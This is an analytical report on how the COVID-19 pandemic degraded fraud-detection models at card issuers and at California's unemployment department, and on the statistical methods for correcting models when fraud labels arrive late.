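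Ajay Bhalla, Mastercard's president of cyber and intelligence solutions, was even more confident in *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2020). He said that people had moved from shops to websites, but that what they bought, the brands they chose and the amounts they spent had not changed too dramatically. Systems could easily handle this shift, he said, because they combined the card number, registered address, delivery address, internet address and type of device, and compared them with the customer's normal purchases.

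In *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* (2020), Visa's consultants warned card issuers that "almost all spending is out-of-pattern", that false positives would inevitably spike and that risk scores would "lose some of their potency". The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* that detectors relying on past behaviour were struggling.

None of these accounts includes an error rate. Excell and Bhalla were defending systems their companies sold, while Visa's consultants were selling issuers help with fixing theirs. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Visa was describing tools that look for unusual spending, and Bhalla was describing systems that also check whether the buyer has the right device and address. "Almost all" is probably an exaggeration, because many people kept buying from the same big companies.

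### Which signals survived

The features that stayed most useful were probably those that tied a purchase to the customer's own device and home. Lockdown changed where customers shopped but gave them no reason to change phones, and a thief with a customer's card number still didn't have the customer's phone. Unfamiliar devices therefore remained much more common among frauds than among honest purchases.

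Working from home was an exception. Bhalla gave the example of a manager who uses a personal laptop to make a one-off purchase with a company card. The card is registered to the office, but the goods are going to a colleague's house. The device, address and purchase are all unusual, so a system might flag the payment even though it is legitimate.

The "new merchant" feature became less reliable at first, but it could partly recover. If the feature checks for purchases in the last six months, an online supermarket no longer counts as new once the issuer has approved the customer's first order there. When businesses reopened, the same rule could wrongly treat a restaurant regular as a first-time customer if she had stayed away for seven months.

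ACI Worldwide reported that use of express shipping and store pickup for online orders had tripled in two weeks. Thieves can use either to get the goods before the cardholder notices, and pickup also lets them avoid giving a home address. Both were still worth checking, but many more honest customers now used them.

The pandemic's effect on purchase amount as a sign of fraud is harder to judge. ACI Worldwide's *Global eCommerce Retail Sales Up 209 Percent in April* (2020) found that the average genuine online purchase in April was $21 lower, while the average attempted fraud was $26 higher. Across all customers, a large amount may therefore have become a stronger sign of fraud, even though a genuine customer's grocery bill could be unusually high for her. The lower average for genuine purchases probably came partly from the loss of expensive travel bookings, which were down 91%.

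Some thieves also moved towards cheaper goods. Pedro Bizarro of the fraud detection company Feedzai told Kahn about "sugar and rice" fraud, in which thieves used stolen cards to buy groceries and other everyday items that were less likely to stand out. A model that treated groceries as safe would have missed more of this fraud.

Food delivery is a rare case where data show how a fraud signal changed. FICO's *Is COVID-19 Leading to More Food Delivery Fraud?* used US card data from 2020 for Grubhub, DoorDash, Postmates and Uber Eats. Fraud losses on these services rose 49% from January to July, but honest spending rose faster, so the fraud rate fell at all four. A model still using January's risk estimates would have overestimated the risk of a takeaway order in July.

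Customers with little card history may have suffered most. New America notes that low-income and nonwhite Americans were more likely to pay cash in shops before the pandemic, so their move to online shopping would have looked especially abrupt. The concern is plausible, but the article gives no data on whether card companies flagged these customers more often.

### The Bank of England's 35%

In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, around 35% of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. This figure, from *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), is the most widely quoted statistic on the subject.

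The Bank received 32 responses but excluded the six from insurers because they were too few to represent that industry. The results therefore cover 26 banks, 17 from the UK and nine from abroad, so 35% means nine banks. Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* wrongly describes the survey as covering 32 UK banks. Although the sample was small, the 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets.

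The figure is weak evidence about card fraud because the survey covered machine learning in general, including lending, customer service and trading, and didn't break down model performance by use. "Financial crime" was a separate item in the same question, so a bank having trouble with its fraud model might have reported it there. Bholat and colleagues thought the cause was probably economic. Unemployment had risen and lenders were letting borrowers postpone mortgage payments, so banks had to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) likewise blamed a downturn that historical data could not have predicted. It also cautioned that the answers distinguished only between small and large effects.

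That explanation fits credit models better than fraud models. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) examined monthly financial records for a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020 to predict who would fall behind on a debt. Until early 2020, the overall shift in the data tracked the shift in the inputs. From February the two diverged, so the chance that a given borrower would pay late was also changing. Lenders had introduced longer payment periods and lower interest rates, which could change who missed a payment without affecting whether a card purchase was genuine.

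Half of the banks in the survey said machine learning and data science had become more important to them, none said less important, and about a third were planning more projects. By contrast, New America, which repeats the 35% figure, says banks were expected to slow their investment in AI.

### What anyone measured

Approval rates alone don't show how many honest customers banks refused, because some rejections are correct. In April 2021 CMSPI, a consulting firm that works for retailers, reported that banks and card companies approved 85% of online payments and 97% of payments in shops. It estimated that one in five online rejections wrongly refused an honest customer, or about three in every 100 attempted online payments.

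American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online* attributes the increase to stricter controls that card issuers introduced during the pandemic. But the announcement, published in PaymentsJournal's *Excessive Online Credit Card Rejections During Pandemic Mean Frustration for Consumers* (2021), gives no earlier figures for comparison. The number of rejections could also have grown without any change in the fraud models. If 15% of payments are online, CMSPI's rates imply that issuers reject 4.8% of all payments. If the online share rises to 25%, issuers reject 6% of all payments, because online payments are rejected more often.

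Issuers also refuse payments for reasons unrelated to fraud. Before the pandemic, they approved about 65% of attempted payments on overdue US accounts, according to FICO. The share fell to about 50% in 2020 as many issuers tightened their credit rules. The overall approval rate therefore reflects these decisions as well as false declines.

Customer surveys are also hard to compare. Javelin's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimated that fraud-related false positives affected about one in 15 US consumers in 2017, while ABA Banking Journal wrote in June 2020 that one in six cardholders had experienced a false decline. The first figure covers one year and the second has no stated period, so the difference doesn't show that the problem got worse.

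Thimonier and colleagues made the best measurement of a card fraud model before and after the start of the pandemic. They studied two sets of payments from the French bank, one from 2018–2019 and the other from 2020–2021, covering customers in two unnamed countries. They trained LightGBM, a gradient boosting program of the same general type as Gen X, on three-quarters of the earlier data and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the later payments.

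They set the threshold so that the model flagged as many payments as there were frauds. At that setting, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent equals the share of frauds caught, and both equal the paper's F1 score. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| LightGBM, trained on the earlier data | Tested on earlier payments | Tested on later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Country A: AUC | 90.0% | 66.5% |
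| Country A: flags that are right | 21.5% | 0.7% |
| Country B: AUC | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| Country B: flags that are right | 17.2% | 0.5% |

In country A, about one in five flagged payments was fraudulent in the earlier data, but fewer than one in 100 was in the later data. A bank using the old model this way would have bothered an honest customer almost every time it acted on a flag.

Thimonier and colleagues also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only from genuine payments and flag whatever looks different. In theory, these should cope better when thieves change tactics, as long as honest customers' spending stays the same, but in 2020 that spending changed too. One method scored each payment by its distance from the most similar genuine payments in the training data, similar to the "out-of-pattern" approach that Visa was worried about. Its AUC fell from 68.9% to 55.6% in country A and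 from 65.9% to 49.3% in country B, where it was no better than guessing. Two simpler detectors changed little, but they had performed poorly from the start.

Fraud models lose accuracy even in quieter times. FICO's *Closing the Gap on Fraud Model Degradation* compared a Falcon model built on data from April 2008 to March 2009 with one built on data from outside that period. On that year's payments, the second model caught 9% fewer accounts with fraud when both models raised ten false alarms for every real case. The French results use different measures, but the drop in performance looks far larger than ordinary model ageing would explain.

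The pandemic can't fully explain the model's poorer results on the later payments. The bank's two datasets were independent, with the break between them at the start of 2020, so any difference in how the bank selected or recorded payments would also have hurt the model. The later payments run to the end of 2021, which gave thieves time to change their methods. The fraud rate may have changed too, but the bank kept it confidential. Testing the model month by month would help separate these causes. Poor results as early as January 2020 would point to the data or to the model's age, while a sudden drop in March would point to the lockdowns.

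## The false fraud flags on California unemployment claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) stopped payments on more than a million unemployment claims that a fraud detection tool had flagged, then asked the claimants to prove who they were. At least 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. Banks and airlines have published almost nothing on how many honest customers they refused that year.

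### A new benefit and a flood of claims

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million unemployment claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as in April 2019, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). The federal government had just created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary benefit for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover.

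Ordinary claims are fairly easy to check because the department compares the wages a worker reports with the employer's payroll records, and the employer can object. Self-employed claimants had no employer to provide records or object. They could also backdate a claim to the week they lost their work, so the first payment on a fraudulent claim could come to several thousand dollars. These details come from *The 2022-23 Budget*, a February 2022 brief by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

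Claims for the new benefit jumped in the summer of 2020, and the department suspected fraud. In September it stopped backdating claims automatically, and fraudulent claims fell sharply. In October it began sending new applicants to ID.me, a company whose software compares a selfie with the applicant's identity document. But the department still had to decide what to do about nearly 10 million earlier claims.

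### The December screening

The department used a tool from Pondera, a fraud detection company that Thomson Reuters had bought in March 2020, to give each of the older claims a fraud score. *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians* (2021), a press release from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, reports that the tool flagged 3.5 million claims. The department had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them. On 26 December it stopped payment on another 1.4 million.

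The Legislative Analyst's Office puts the number of suspended claims at 1.1 million. The figures probably differ because the department sent only 1.1 million of the 1.4 million claimants to verify their identity, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*.

The department did not warn claimants before suspending their accounts. Some learned on New Year's Eve that their accounts had been suspended over fraud, with no further explanation, ABC7 News reported. According to a timeline from the California Senate Republican Caucus (2024), which cites the television station KRON 4, the department suspended every claim the algorithm flagged without first reviewing any of them.

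On 6 January, the department began sending claimants instructions for restoring their benefits. They had to verify their identity through ID.me or lose their claims permanently. The department extended the deadline from 10 days to 30 because of long waits at ID.me, KHSU (2021) reported. Once ID.me confirmed a claimant's identity, the department usually restarted the claim within two or three days. Even so, honest claimants went several weeks without benefits, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022).

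### How many flags were wrong

If 600,000 of the 1.1 million suspended claims were legitimate, about 55% of those flags were wrong, and the department wrongly stopped about 6% of the nearly 10 million claims screened. If the total suspended was instead 1.4 million, and the additional 300,000 claims were all fraudulent, the share of wrong flags falls to 43%.

Otherwise these figures are minimums, because the department treated a claim as legitimate only after the claimant had verified their identity. Many people had not tried. Pacific Coast Business Times gives the position on 18 February 2021, about six weeks after the instructions began going out:

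| Outcome by 18 February 2021 | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

An email might have gone unopened because a thief had abandoned the account, or because a claimant had used up their benefits and had no reason to log in. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the second was true of many honest claimants, and that others had given up in frustration after trying to send documents.

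A missing reply is weak evidence of fraud. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because identity documents had not arrived in time or because its staff had not processed them. Each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. Roughly 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78% of cases. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the department was probably wrong less often about those who didn't, but many of them must have been eligible too.

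Some of the claimants who didn't respond were surely thieves. In an earlier crackdown, Bank of America froze about 350,000 benefit cards at the department's direction. By February 2021, only about 16,000 of the cardholders, or 5%, had confirmed their identity, according to a letter from the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021). If most of the cardholders had been honest, far more would probably have replied.

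If half of the 500,000 unverified claimants in the December group were honest, 77% of the flags were wrong. But proof of identity does not prove eligibility. A few of the 600,000 who proved their identity may have been collecting benefits under their own names while working, which would lower that share.

### Which criteria raised the flags

Neither the department nor Thomson Reuters seems to have published the criteria. A month after the suspensions, the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, could not tell what information the department had used (*Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD*, 2021). The department's director replied in February that fraud detection tools had identified the claims using "data-driven metrics".

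State law lets the department withhold details of its fraud methods, and the department did not have all of those details itself. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, which covers 2020 to 2022, describes some of the vendors' information as proprietary. The department planned to ask for new contract terms that would give it all the information it needed to evaluate the tools.

According to the department's assessment, the tool can look for claims that share a home address, email address or internet address, claims in the names of dead people, and unusual patterns of behaviour. In May 2020 Coss, a Thomson Reuters vice president, advised states in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in the COVID-19 Era* to look for the same shared details and to check new claimants against death and prison records. Neither document identifies which alerts stopped payments in December.

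The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, describes a tool with much more specific alerts in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which says the tool flagged people for travelling 25 miles or more to a big store, or for checking the balance on a benefit card 12 or more times a year. Those alerts come from documents about the District of Columbia's benefits and concern shopping with a benefit card. There is no sign that California used them to judge unemployment claims.

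### Changed claimants or crude rules

The pandemic weakened the shared address more clearly than any other signal the tool could use. Unemployment in California rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. If two workers share a home and their risks of unemployment are independent, the chance that both are out of work rises from 0.18% to 2.6%, about fourteenfold, even though the unemployment rate rose less than fourfold. Lockdowns also closed whole trades at once, so couples who both worked in restaurants were likely to claim in the same week.

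Thieves also used shared addresses, often on a much larger scale. The State Auditor described someone who had recently moved and received more than 65 pieces of mail from the department, addressed to at least 15 people. Flagging addresses with 15 claims would probably catch mostly fraud, but lowering the threshold to two would catch many couples and flatmates. Outsiders can't tell which kind of rule California used without seeing the tool's criteria.

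The new federal benefit also brought in self-employed people claiming for the first time, who normally have no payroll records. Meanwhile, fraud became far more common. In 2019 the department investigated only 14 cases of impostor fraud, in which a thief claims benefits in someone else's name. For the pandemic period, the state estimated that fraud accounted for $18.7 billion of $146 billion in federal benefits (13%) and $1.3 billion of $35 billion in state benefits (4%). As in the airline example, the higher rate of fraud should have made each flag more likely to be right.

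Distribution shift therefore plausibly caused some of the false flags, but the department had little excuse for them. It ran the screening nine months into the pandemic, when it knew its claimants had changed. It had also been flagging too many people for years. Before it had the tool, it sent about 40% of applicants for manual identity checks. A team the governor appointed to investigate delays found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged.

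In January 2022 the department had Thomson Reuters recalibrate the rules to flag fewer legitimate claimants while stopping at least as much fraud. If that worked, the earlier rules had been broader than necessary. The same rules' error rate on 2019 claims would show how much the pandemic contributed to the false flags, but no such figure is public.

Stopping payments before checking the claims probably did more harm than the tool's error rate. As many as 45% of the flags may have been right, which would be excellent for card fraud. Only about one in five of the French bank model's flags were right, even on its earlier data. But a cardholder can clear up a false alarm by answering a text message, while wrongly flagged claimants lost their income for weeks.

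Thomson Reuters had advised against such delays. Coss wrote that fraud checks must not interfere with or delay unemployment payments, and the small print of his guide barred customers from using the company's data to decide who was eligible for government benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested instead giving claimants 30 days to prove their identity before stopping payments.

A four-week notice period would have cost about $1.3 billion if each of the 500,000 unverified claims was worth $330 a week, the average state benefit, plus a $300 federal supplement. The real sum would have been smaller, since many of those claimants had run out of benefits and some were honest. Still, the department could pay an honest claimant late, but would have struggled to recover money sent to a thief.

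### The department's case and the $125 billion

The department ordered the screening while under heavy criticism for letting fraud through. The State Auditor found that about $10.4 billion of the $111 billion the department paid between March and December 2020 went to claims it later thought might be fraudulent. An estimated $810 million went to claims in the names of prisoners. Thieves collected $2 million at a single address in Roseville, including $21,000 in the name of Senator Dianne Feinstein, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's unemployment fraud reaches at least $20 billion*.

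The auditor blamed the department for acting too slowly, and district attorneys had recommended Pondera. A column in CalMatters (2021) complained that the department had cancelled its contract with a firm that flagged suspicious claims and rehired the firm only after the fraud became obvious.

Estimates of the fraud have the same weakness as the flags because they include people who never confirmed their identity. For this reason, the Legislative Analyst's Office thought the $1.3 billion estimate for the regular state programme was too high, and that the true figure might be as low as $100 million. It did not dispute that fraud in the federal programme was enormous.

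In May 2022 EDD credited its new measures, including ID.me and Thomson Reuters, with blocking an estimated $125 billion in attempted fraud. It did not explain how it calculated that figure. A more recent EDD page, *Our Response to Fraud*, attributes the whole amount to ID.me. In 2021 Thomson Reuters had credited Pondera with preventing $60 billion of fraud in California, Government Technology reported. EDD's own assessment later put the amount Pondera prevented from 2020 to 2022 at $10.6 billion.

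That assessment's itemised amounts for those three years add up to only about $43 billion of the $125 billion, mostly from the department's internal identity checks. They include no amount for fraud blocked by ID.me, which estimates that it stopped 2.6 million fraudulent applicants. To make up the other $82 billion, each of those applicants would have to account for about $31,000, or 49 weeks of benefits at $630 a week. So the $125 billion looks more like an estimate of what thieves could have taken if nobody had caught them than of what the state would have lost.

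The assessment also describes the right way to test a fraud detector, which is to compare its predictions with the department's final decision on each claim and count how many were correct and incorrect, but it doesn't give those counts.

### The complaint and the tools in use now

In February 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised legislators to reject new contracts for the Thomson Reuters tool, but the department kept the tool. The office argued that it had harmed several hundred thousand legitimate claimants and was unlikely to be useful now that ID.me was checking identities.

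EPIC filed its complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, on 3 January 2024. It accused Thomson Reuters of unfair and deceptive practices and of breaking the federal law on consumer reports. It asked the FTC to investigate, halt the practices and seek deletion of the fraud detection system. EPIC used California as a central example and put the tool's accuracy there at 46%, a figure that favors Thomson Reuters because it counts every unverified claimant as a fraudster. The FTC does not have to act on a complaint from an outside group, and it normally keeps its investigations confidential. In 2026 the department still listed Thomson Reuters among its vendors.

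Identity checks have changed more. Socure, another verification company, began verifying unemployment applicants in August 2025 and all of the department's online benefit customers in June 2026. More than 80% of them finish within seconds, according to EDD (2026). The system checks the applicant's device and whether the internet address is foreign or domestic (Route Fifty, *California rolls out AI-powered ID verification for benefits*, 2025), so most people no longer have to start with a selfie.

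The Thomson Reuters tool now has a smaller role. It screens new claims for other warning signs, such as a suspicious mailing address or a claimant who is in prison, and helps staff check applications made by phone or on paper. It stopped 5,526 unemployment claims in the first nine months of 2024, compared with 247,220 in all of 2021, according to the department's 2025 edition of the *Fraud Tools Assessment*. The department also uses the tool for disability insurance, but there staff review flagged claims before deciding whether to act.

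## Correcting fraud models when the true answers arrive late

The obvious way to fix an outdated fraud model is to retrain it on recent data, but a bank often doesn't know which recent payments were fraudulent. If it approves a fraudulent payment, it may not find out for more than a month. If it declines a payment, it may never learn whether it was right. California learned that at least 600,000 of its fraud flags were wrong because the claimants came forward to prove who they were. Shoppers seldom do that when a bank declines a payment, and instead try another card or give up.

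### Late labels and missing labels

Most fraud labels begin with a chargeback. Gal (2023), in *Travel Is on the Rebound*, puts the average time from order to chargeback at 34 days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, published a fuller timetable from the payments company Ant International, covering payments made in April and May 2026:

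| Days after the payment | Share of fraud labels received |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

The shares count only labels that had arrived by late October, so the true delays are a little longer.

A bank assumes a payment was genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint. Until customers report them, last week's frauds look like honest purchases in the bank's records. If reports came in evenly over the 30 days after each fraud, a bank that trained a model on the past month's payments would have labels for about half of the frauds. The model would treat the rest as honest purchases.

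Some labels are also wrong. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that cardholders overlook some frauds and dispute some charges for reasons other than fraud. Gal describes otherwise honest travellers who use chargebacks to recover money for trips they can no longer take. After the mass cancellations of 2020, an airline that counted every chargeback as fraud would have trained its model on cancelled trips mislabelled as fraud.

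The two problems combine in this hypothetical week at a British bank. The first national lockdown began on the evening of Monday 23 March 2020. The bank treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within 60 days.

| Day | Event | When the bank learns the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 24 March | The model declines Ann's first online grocery order, placed at midnight | Never, because she pays with another bank's card |
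| Wednesday 25 March | The model approves a similar order from Ben | 24 May, after 60 days without a dispute |
| Thursday 26 March | A thief buys groceries with Carla's card number, and the model approves the order | About 29 April, when her dispute arrives |
| Friday 27 March | The model flags Dev's order, and an investigator phones him | The same day |
| Saturday 28 March | The team retrains the model on payments with settled labels | Apart from early disputes and phone checks, the newest of these payments date from 28 January |

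Saturday's new model contains barely more information about the lockdown than the old one. By June the bank can add Ben's and Carla's orders, but Ann's will still be missing.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures how badly a delay hurts by dividing it by the time the change takes:

ρ = Δ / W

The ratio ρ = Δ/W compares the label delay, Δ, with the time the old pattern takes to change into the new one, W. At ρ = 0.25, labels arrive while the pattern they describe still holds, but at ρ = 2 that pattern has gone by the time they arrive. If shoppers changed their habits over two weeks, a 34-day delay gives a ρ of about 2.4.

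The ratio describes the switch itself, but late labels can still help if the new pattern lasts. Lockdown habits continued for months, so a chargeback from late March was still useful in May. But the rush home from France in August 2020 was over in a weekend, long before an airline could have learned from the resulting chargebacks.

Ann's missing label does more lasting damage. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a measurement of accuracy is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the right answer, but biased if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. Waiting longer doesn't remove that bias.

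Suppose customers place 100,000 late-night grocery orders during a lockdown, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are fraudulent. The model declines 20,000 orders, including 600 of the frauds. If the bank records all the declined orders as fraud in its training data, 20,400 of the 100,000 orders will be labeled as fraud, or 20.4%. If it leaves the declined orders out, the data will contain 400 frauds among 80,000 orders, or 0.5%, half the true rate.

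Recording declined payments as fraud without verifying them is common practice, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022). A bank that does this trains its next model to repeat the last one's mistakes. The paper simulated the process over several rounds of training, starting with a model that wrongly flagged some groups of customers more often than others. The gap tended to widen as the false labels accumulated, even after the researchers adjusted the model to make it fairer.

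### Overrides and higher thresholds

A manual override, such as those American Express wrote in 2020, takes effect the same day and needs no labels. If the model is declining ordinary grocery orders, for example, staff can write a rule to let them through. But staff have to spot each problem themselves and remember to remove the rule when it no longer applies. Thieves can also exploit these rules. If a rule approves every grocery order under £200, a thief who discovers the limit can keep each order below it.

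An override also changes the data for any model that comes after it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a shop with one fraud check at login and another at payment. When developers improve the login check, different thieves reach the payment check, and the payment check's training data go out of date even though nobody outside the company has changed their behaviour.

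Raising the threshold for an alert is even quicker. Michal Pechoucek of the security company Avast told Kahn that companies with too many false positives would either switch their systems off or raise the threshold, which could let more fraud through.

A bank can easily work out the cost of raising its threshold if it knows how its scores are distributed. Suppose it handles a million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and declines every payment that scores above 0.7. In normal times, it stops 1,400 frauds and wrongly declines 5,000 honest payments. In lockdown, the wrongly declined payments triple to 15,000. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces them to 5,000, but the bank then stops only 800 frauds. If the average fraud costs $100, the 600 extra frauds cost $60,000, or $6 for each honest payment spared. Raising the threshold is worthwhile if a false decline costs the bank more than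 $6 in lost business and phone calls.

The lockdown inflated the scores of some purchases, such as midnight grocery orders, and left others about right. Raising a single threshold for all purchases lets the grocery orders through, but also lets through risky purchases that the model was still scoring correctly. The bank could set a separate threshold for groceries, but that would be another override.

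Airlines had a further reason to hesitate before approving more bookings, because falling sales could inflate their measured fraud rates. Gal explains that some card programmes divide the chargebacks submitted in a month by that month's sales, and put merchants with high rates under monitoring. Suppose an airline took 100,000 bookings in February 2020, of which 1% were fraudulent, and only 25,000 in April. If the 1,000 chargebacks arrived in April, its fraud rate would appear to be 4%, even if it had sold no fraudulent tickets since February.

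### Training on less data

A shorter training window removes old habits from the data. Kahn reported that Feedzai, whose customers included Citigroup and Lloyds Bank, had retrained its models in response to the pandemic. Its chief science officer, Pedro Bizarro, said that a few years earlier Feedzai would have needed at least 12 months of data to train a good model, but now got the same results from a few months. For a large national bank, he said, even five days of data contained tens of millions of transactions, enough to train a good model easily.

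He was probably right about the volume. If a bank processes 20 million payments in five days and 0.2% are fraudulent, it has 40,000 frauds to learn from. If half of those involve a merchant that is new to the customer, the margin of error on that share is about 0.5 percentage points. A small online shop with 10,000 payments in the same five days would have 20 frauds and a margin of about 22 points, so its model could easily learn a pattern that arose by chance.

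The labels are a bigger problem. If chargebacks arrived at Ant's rate, and evenly over the first month, only about 5% of those 40,000 frauds, or roughly 2,200, would have labels at the end of the five days. Nearly 38,000 would still look genuine. The bank could wait three months for most of the remaining labels, but the data would no longer be fresh. Phone calls from investigators would help, as would alerts that customers answer by text. Bizarro didn't tell Kahn how Feedzai dealt with this, and he gave no accuracy figures.

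In a blog post written almost three months into the crisis, Feedzai, by contrast, reported that it had not needed to adjust its models or their thresholds. The training data already included other customers' large grocery orders and the Black Friday rush, so panic buying was not entirely new to the models. Their features also update as customers spend. A model might compare a card's spending in the past week with its average over the previous six or eight weeks, so a customer who keeps buying more groceries gradually stops looking unusual. This baseline adjusts without anyone changing the formula or waiting for labels.

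The evidence in the post is weak. It says alert rates were flat and the number of alerts was very stable while transactions fell steeply. Both can't be true if the rate means alerts per transaction. It also says the amount of fraud held steady, so fraud must have become a larger share of payments. The two accounts may describe different customers, or Bizarro may have been describing what Feedzai could do rather than what it had done everywhere. Neither account is good evidence that five-day training worked during the pandemic.

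Frequent retraining helps in ordinary conditions, though less than one might hope. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested fraud models on 16,140 transactions from nine weeks at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, 813 of them fraudulent. They compared a fixed model with one of the same type that they retrained periodically. When both blocked 5% of transactions, the retrained model caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud, and the share of its blocked transactions that were fraudulent was 4.2 points higher.

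Retraining can also waste effort. Many companies update their models every night, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), a thesis that recommends updating only when the new model is better than the old one. During a sudden shift, a company has few confirmed labels for comparing the two.

### Combining models

One way round the delay is to keep two models, one for reliable old labels and one for scarce new ones. Carcillo and colleagues trained their first model on the delayed labels and their second on investigators' answers about recent alerts. The final score is a weighted average:

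score = w × (feedback model's score) + (1 − w) × (delayed model's score)

In the British bank's case, the delayed model might give a midnight grocery order a score of 0.9, while the feedback model, trained on calls to customers like Dev, might give it 0.3. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.6, below a threshold of 0.7, so the order goes through. However, investigators look only at purchases the system has already flagged, so the feedback model is trained on few ordinary ones. The feedback model also depends on having enough investigators. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’*, written during the pandemic, reported that many financial firms had fewer staff and were investigating fewer alerts, more slowly.

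Other companies combine different kinds of detector. Martin Rehak of the security startup Resistant AI told Kahn that his company used four or five machine learning modules for each decision because it didn't trust any single one. Pechoucek, an investor in the startup, warned that modules working independently would raise more false alarms unless somebody merged their results statistically. For example, if five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest payments, independently of one another, and the bank declines every payment that at least one of them flags, it will decline 4.9% of honest payments.

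Chartis Research recommended adding unsupervised models, which need no fraud labels. But these include anomaly detectors like the ones that did poorly on the French bank's later payments, so the advice is more useful against a new kind of theft than during a lockdown.

### Paying for labels

To find out for sure whether the purchases it declines are legitimate, a bank has to let some of them through. It can approve a small random share of flagged purchases and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute.

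In the grocery example, the model declined 20,000 orders. Suppose the bank had approved one in 50 of them at random, or 400 orders. About 12 would have been fraudulent. Each represents 50 frauds among the declined orders, which gives an estimate of 600 for that group. Adding the 400 frauds among the approved orders gives 1,000 in 100,000, the true rate of 1%. With a sample this small, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.7% and 1.3%, which is closer to the true rate than either 20.4% or 0.5%.

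If each fraud costs $100, the bank pays $1,200 for this information, and 388 honest customers get their groceries. The bank has to choose the orders at random, because if staff approve only those that look safest, it learns nothing about the rest. It would also be wise to exclude very large purchases and limit each card to one such approval, or thieves could keep trying. A random sample supplies the missing labels, but they still arrive as late as any other chargeback.

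Ant tested a new fraud model on payments to small and medium-sized businesses from 8 June to 2 August 2026. It scored the payments but did not act on the scores because, as Han and colleagues note, blocked transactions cannot produce chargebacks. This allowed a clean comparison with its existing model, which it refitted repeatedly, but few companies would accept eight weeks of unblocked fraud to get one. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for the existing model.

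The new model also needs fewer labels. Han and colleagues first trained it on 24.5 million payment histories without any fraud labels. It was given the start of a customer's history and had to pick out that customer's later behaviour from that of other customers with similar levels of activity. They then trained it to recognise fraud. On payments from a digital wallet, the model trained with 76 labelled frauds caught 27.8% of the fraud while flagging 0.5% of payments. Without the first stage, the same network caught 10.4%, even when trained with all 732 labelled frauds.

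A model that can learn from 76 frauds could in principle adapt to a lockdown weeks sooner, but nobody has tested it in one. If everyone's habits changed, the unlabelled histories would also be out of date. In live use across Ant's businesses, the value of recorded chargebacks was 37.7% lower with the model than with the existing system. That result is provisional because the company stopped counting 11 days after the trial ended, before many of the last chargebacks had arrived.

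Face recognition developers could get labeled examples much more easily than banks could, because they could draw masks onto photographs of people whose identity they already knew. A bank can't alter last year's purchase records to show how each customer would have shopped in a lockdown.

### Watching for drift without labels

Until labels arrive, a bank can at least check whether its customers' behaviour has changed. The most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin in the training data, p, with the share now, q:

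PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins can't cancel each other out. IATA's booking figures for May 2019 and May 2020 make a convenient example:

| Time between booking and departure | May 2019 (p) | May 2020 (q) | (q − p) ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.189 |
| 4 to 20 days | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| More than 20 days | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.105 |
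| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.297 |

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 indicates a significant shift, so 0.297 would have set off an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that the convention comes from practice and has no theoretical basis.

An airline could have learned from the alarm that people were booking later, but not whether the late bookings were honest. The PSI measures changes in the inputs, P(x), but not in how likely a booking with given inputs is to be fraudulent, P(y | x). It would therefore be exactly the same if thieves had made all the extra late bookings.

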